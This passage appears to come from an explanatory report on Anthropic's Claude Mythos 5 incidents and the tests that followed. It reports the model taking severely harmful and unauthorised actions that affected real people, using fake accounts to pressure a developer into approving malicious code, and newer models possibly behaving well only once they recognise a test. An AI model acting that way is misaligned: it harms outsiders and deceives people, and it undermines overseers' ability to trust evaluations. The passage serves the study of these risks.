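Anthropic has also built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of one scenario, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results don't show how they would behave if they believed real people were involved.

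The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile seen similar behaviour from Mythos 5 in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration error can't explain the model's actions in those tests.

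*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. If the developer thought the accounts belonged to different people, he would have mistaken one agent's request for several independent opinions.

XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in these tests. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in tests but different behaviour outside them.

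METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. Its investigators could help settle the disagreement by comparing runs with and without signs that the model is being tested. They would need an environment that the model believes is real but that is isolated enough to protect outsiders if the model misbehaves.
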